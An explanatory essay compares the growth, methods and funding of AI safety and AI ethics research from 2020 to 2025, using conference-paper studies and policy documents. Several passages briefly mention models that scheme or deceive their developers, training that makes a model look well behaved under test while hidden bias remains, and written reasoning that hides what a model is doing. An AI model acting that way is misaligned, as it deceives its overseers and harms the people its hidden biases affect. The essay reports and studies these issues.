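At least one international research agenda drew on a list of risks that no longer includes bias and privacy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* took its research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and other recent agendas. Participants included academics, AI developers, government representatives and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Funders may well consult the agenda to learn what experts consider important, though it doesn't allocate money itself.

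The connection between a government's priorities and research funding is more direct in Britain. In July 2025, five months after excluding bias from its remit, the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation in April 2025. Both decisions could move researchers away from rights harms, but they came from the governments' views of security and diversity rather than from laws on frontier models. Those views may also have influenced the laws.

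About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 of the 2025 total worked on technical problems. These are rough estimates that cover only organisations that identify with the field. Comparable figures for fairness research are hard to find.

Most of the recent growth in safety research came from papers with no identifiable connection to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 had such a connection, compared with about 150 of 954 in 2026. The largest such funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), paid for many of the earlier projects, but most of the newer authors came from outside its network. Acknowledgements don't list every grant, so the true number of connected papers is probably somewhat higher.

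### What researchers published from 2020 to 2025

*Whose Safety?* is the most detailed study of the last step. Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. Seven cover machine learning or language technology, and three cover AI ethics.

An AI model first assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It had instructions to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, so that the study wouldn't lose relevant papers. This left 8,374 papers. A second version of the model then read their abstracts with longer instructions and removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing. The final set had 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

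To check the results, Silva and Oduro ran a model from a different developer on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases, and on whether its abstract mentioned harm to people in 85%. They also agreed in 85% of cases on whether the concern was central enough to count, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most papers passed this test. One of the researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the study's original label in 73% of them. The broad trends are therefore fairly reliable and the exact counts less so, though both models may sometimes have made the same mistake.

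Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. That year it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. The two fields also used very different evidence:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Study systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
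| Mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |

With an automated metric, such as the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refuses, researchers can test a model on thousands of requests without meeting anyone it affects. That suits some questions, but it would not show whether a hiring manager relies too heavily on a biased score.

The 11% of abstracts that Silva and Oduro counted as mentioning harm to people do not include those that referred only to catastrophic risk or, in general terms, to "harmful content". A paper on preventing a deadly pandemic could therefore be among the other 89%. The figure is good evidence that safety researchers seldom discuss harms to particular people or groups, but it does not mean that they are indifferent to human welfare.

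The share also barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020 to 2022 to 11.3% in 2023 to 2025. If new rules or company policies had been drawing safety researchers away from harms to people, the share would probably have fallen.

### Few papers on the dangers the laws name

Another of Silva and Oduro's findings is awkward for the critics' argument. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the following four subjects, which are closely related to the dangers in the frontier laws:

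- Scheming and deception, where a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend: 14 papers.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities: 11 papers.
- Control, meaning methods that limit the damage even if a model is untrustworthy: 2 papers.
- Biological risk: 1 paper.

Three other subjects made up 72% of safety papers. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, had 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, had 422, and alignment training had 398. All three can help reduce catastrophic risk, but they also have many other uses.

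If the legal categories strongly shaped conference research, there would probably be far more than 28 papers on these dangers. But the count could have missed relevant work. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper one main subject, so a paper on getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot could count as red-teaming. They also excluded workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests.

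Much of the work on dangerous capabilities is never presented at a conference. Companies describe their tests in system cards, government institutes publish their own reports, and some results on biological weapons are too sensitive to publish. The effect described in the first step of the critics' argument could therefore be large inside companies without showing up in counts of conference papers.

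The number also depends on who classifies the papers. With a different classification and 2026 included, the same four subjects account for about 100 of 2,328 safety papers, still only about 4%, at the three largest machine-learning conferences.

Counting companies' own publications would cover some of the missing work, but a blogger who tried this warned in *how much of ai labs research is safety* that even an accurate count may have little connection to what readers want to know. A company can publish many minor safety papers while keeping its most important tests private.

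### How the definition of safety affects the count

Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in company frameworks. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI, but not general work on making models reliable. Other researchers have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Study | Coverage | What counts as safety | Safety papers | Ethics or fairness papers |
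|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Work on highly capable AI | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Also robustness and explanation | 2,874, plus 609 on both | 2,959, plus 609 on both |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2025 only | Keywords on security and safety | 641 | 462 |

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the papers that appear in both studies. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, but only 27% of those classed as safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. Researchers largely agree on what counts as ethics research and disagree mainly about what counts as safety research.

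The definition also partly determines how often safety papers discuss race. Silva and Oduro's instructions normally classed studies of social bias in language models as ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities, but this is less surprising because most studies of racial bias were counted as ethics.

Silva and Oduro also looked at how researchers described racial harm, regardless of how the paper was classified. Of 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, only 3 described the harm in the language of safety. This is stronger evidence of a divide in how researchers think, but calling a harm "bias" instead of a safety problem doesn't mean that researchers neglect it.

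In Stanford HAI's broader count, the change looks much smaller. Papers on security and safety rose by 23% between 2024 and 2025, and papers on fairness and bias rose by 13%. Responsible AI research of all kinds made up about 8% of accepted papers at the four general AI conferences in 2025, about the same share as in 2019.

### Did the rules cause the growth?

The frontier laws probably did not cause the growth in safety research, which began before they applied. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, an increase from 1.5% to 4.0% of accepted papers. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and California's SB 53 in January 2026. The study ends too early to show how the binding rules affected research, because NeurIPS, the last of the big machine-learning conferences in 2025, closed submissions in May, two months before the EU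 published the Code.

Company frameworks could have affected research earlier, but there was little time for them to do so either. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, the month papers were due for one of the main 2024 conferences. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a simpler explanation. It made language models a popular subject for all kinds of research, and companies soon released models that academics could download and study.

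The papers' subjects fit that explanation. In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about understanding how models work, although there were only 34 papers that year. By 2025, about 60% were about attacking models, defending them, testing them for risks or training them to behave. Many of these problems became urgent only once millions of people were using chatbots.

Safety research grew without reducing the number of papers on ethics or race. Ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while the total number of accepted papers roughly tripled. Papers focused on race increased from 17 to 69 and stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research throughout.

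Some crowding out could still have happened. Ethics research might have grown faster if students, supervisors and conference reviewers had not become so interested in safety. Publication counts can't measure what those people would otherwise have done.

The Code offers a better test over the next few years, because its compulsory list kept manipulation but dropped discrimination. If compulsory categories direct research, tests and papers on manipulation should grow faster from 2026 than those on discrimination, especially at companies that signed the Code. Researchers would have to allow for other causes, such as the American government's hostility to work on diversity.

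### Separate communities and company priorities

The division between safety and ethics researchers is older than the laws. Roytburg and Miller examined who had written papers together at their twelve conferences, and report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected by a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

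The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of it reflects how academic networks work in general. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so many researchers know something of both subjects, even if they mostly work with people from one.

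Companies have an unusually strong influence on what other researchers read. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The companies' most influential work was on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

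Few company or university researchers studied what happens once people use the systems. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss some relevant work. The universities' share was only slightly higher, which suggests that corporate priorities aren't the only problem. Outsiders rarely get the records needed to study how people use a commercial chatbot.

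Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choices on commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk. Their data show what companies published but can't be used to separate these two causes. Both predate the frontier laws, however, so the laws are a less likely source of the pattern.

### Where alignment and fairness research overlap

Some alignment methods can harm people's rights. For example, developers often use software to remove abusive text before they train a model. If the people who labelled examples for that software mistook African American English for rudeness, the software learns to make the same mistake. It then deletes too many harmless sentences in that dialect, so the model is trained on less of it and processes it less accurately.

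Training a model on human preferences can cause a similar problem. If raters prefer standard English, the model learns that dialect is a worse way to answer. Silva and Oduro list several studies that found such harms from detoxification, hate-speech detectors and alignment training. These studies were presented as ethics research, although the methods they examined are also safety measures.

Alignment training can also hide a prejudice without removing it. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers. The models matched the African American English writers with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed this hidden prejudice. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) describes the same problem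 in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which still favoured men for leadership roles even though their developers had taken steps to reduce explicit bias.

Dialect prejudice in language models should concern alignment researchers whatever they think about discrimination law. One of their central worries is that training may teach a model to look well behaved during tests without changing its underlying tendencies. Dialect prejudice is a real example of this that they can measure in existing models.

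Interpretability research can help with both catastrophic risks and harms to rights. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that watching a model's behaviour may not be enough to detect deception, or discrimination that depends on how the model reaches a decision. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, tested language models on hiring decisions. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black and female applicants.

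Karvonen and Marks next found patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This reduced the gap to under 2.5% in every test. A reviewer who read only the models' written reasoning would have missed the bias, because it did not appear there. For the same reason, written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether a model is deceiving its developers.

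The Code's list of risky model tendencies reflects some of this overlap, since it includes both resistance to changes in a model's goals and discriminatory bias. A signatory that already examines its model's internals for such resistance could use many of the same tools to look for bias, though the Code might not require it to.

Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 chapter that training methods meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. For instance, stronger privacy reduced fairness. Separate teams running separate tests could easily miss such effects. Roytburg and Miller therefore propose benchmarks that a model can pass only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly.

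### The case for concentrating on extreme risks

Supporters of the current emphasis can answer that it corrects earlier neglect. In 2020, the ten conferences studied in *Whose Safety?* accepted about nine times as many ethics papers as safety papers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's research-tracking project ETO, found that safety was still a small part of AI research in both the United States and China. An extra researcher may achieve more on a problem that few others are studying, particularly if society has only one chance to solve it.

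The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar reason for its narrower scope. It concentrates on frontier risks because scientists understand them least, and policymakers have to act before the evidence is complete. On this view, the report leaves out bias because other researchers already know a lot about it, and the omission is not a judgment of how serious bias is.

This is a good argument for more work on loss of control and biological risk, but a weaker one for the growth that took place. Most of the new safety papers were on popular subjects such as red-teaming and alignment training. Some of that work will help with extreme risks, but little of the growth was in the subjects that supporters consider most neglected.

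Some harms to rights are also neglected, which is a reason to study them. Most of the 4,226 ethics papers were on well-established topics such as technical definitions of fairness and privacy. Over the six years, the ten conferences accepted only 67 papers that were mainly audits of particular systems for bias or similar harms, and 18 mainly about anti-discrimination and rights law.
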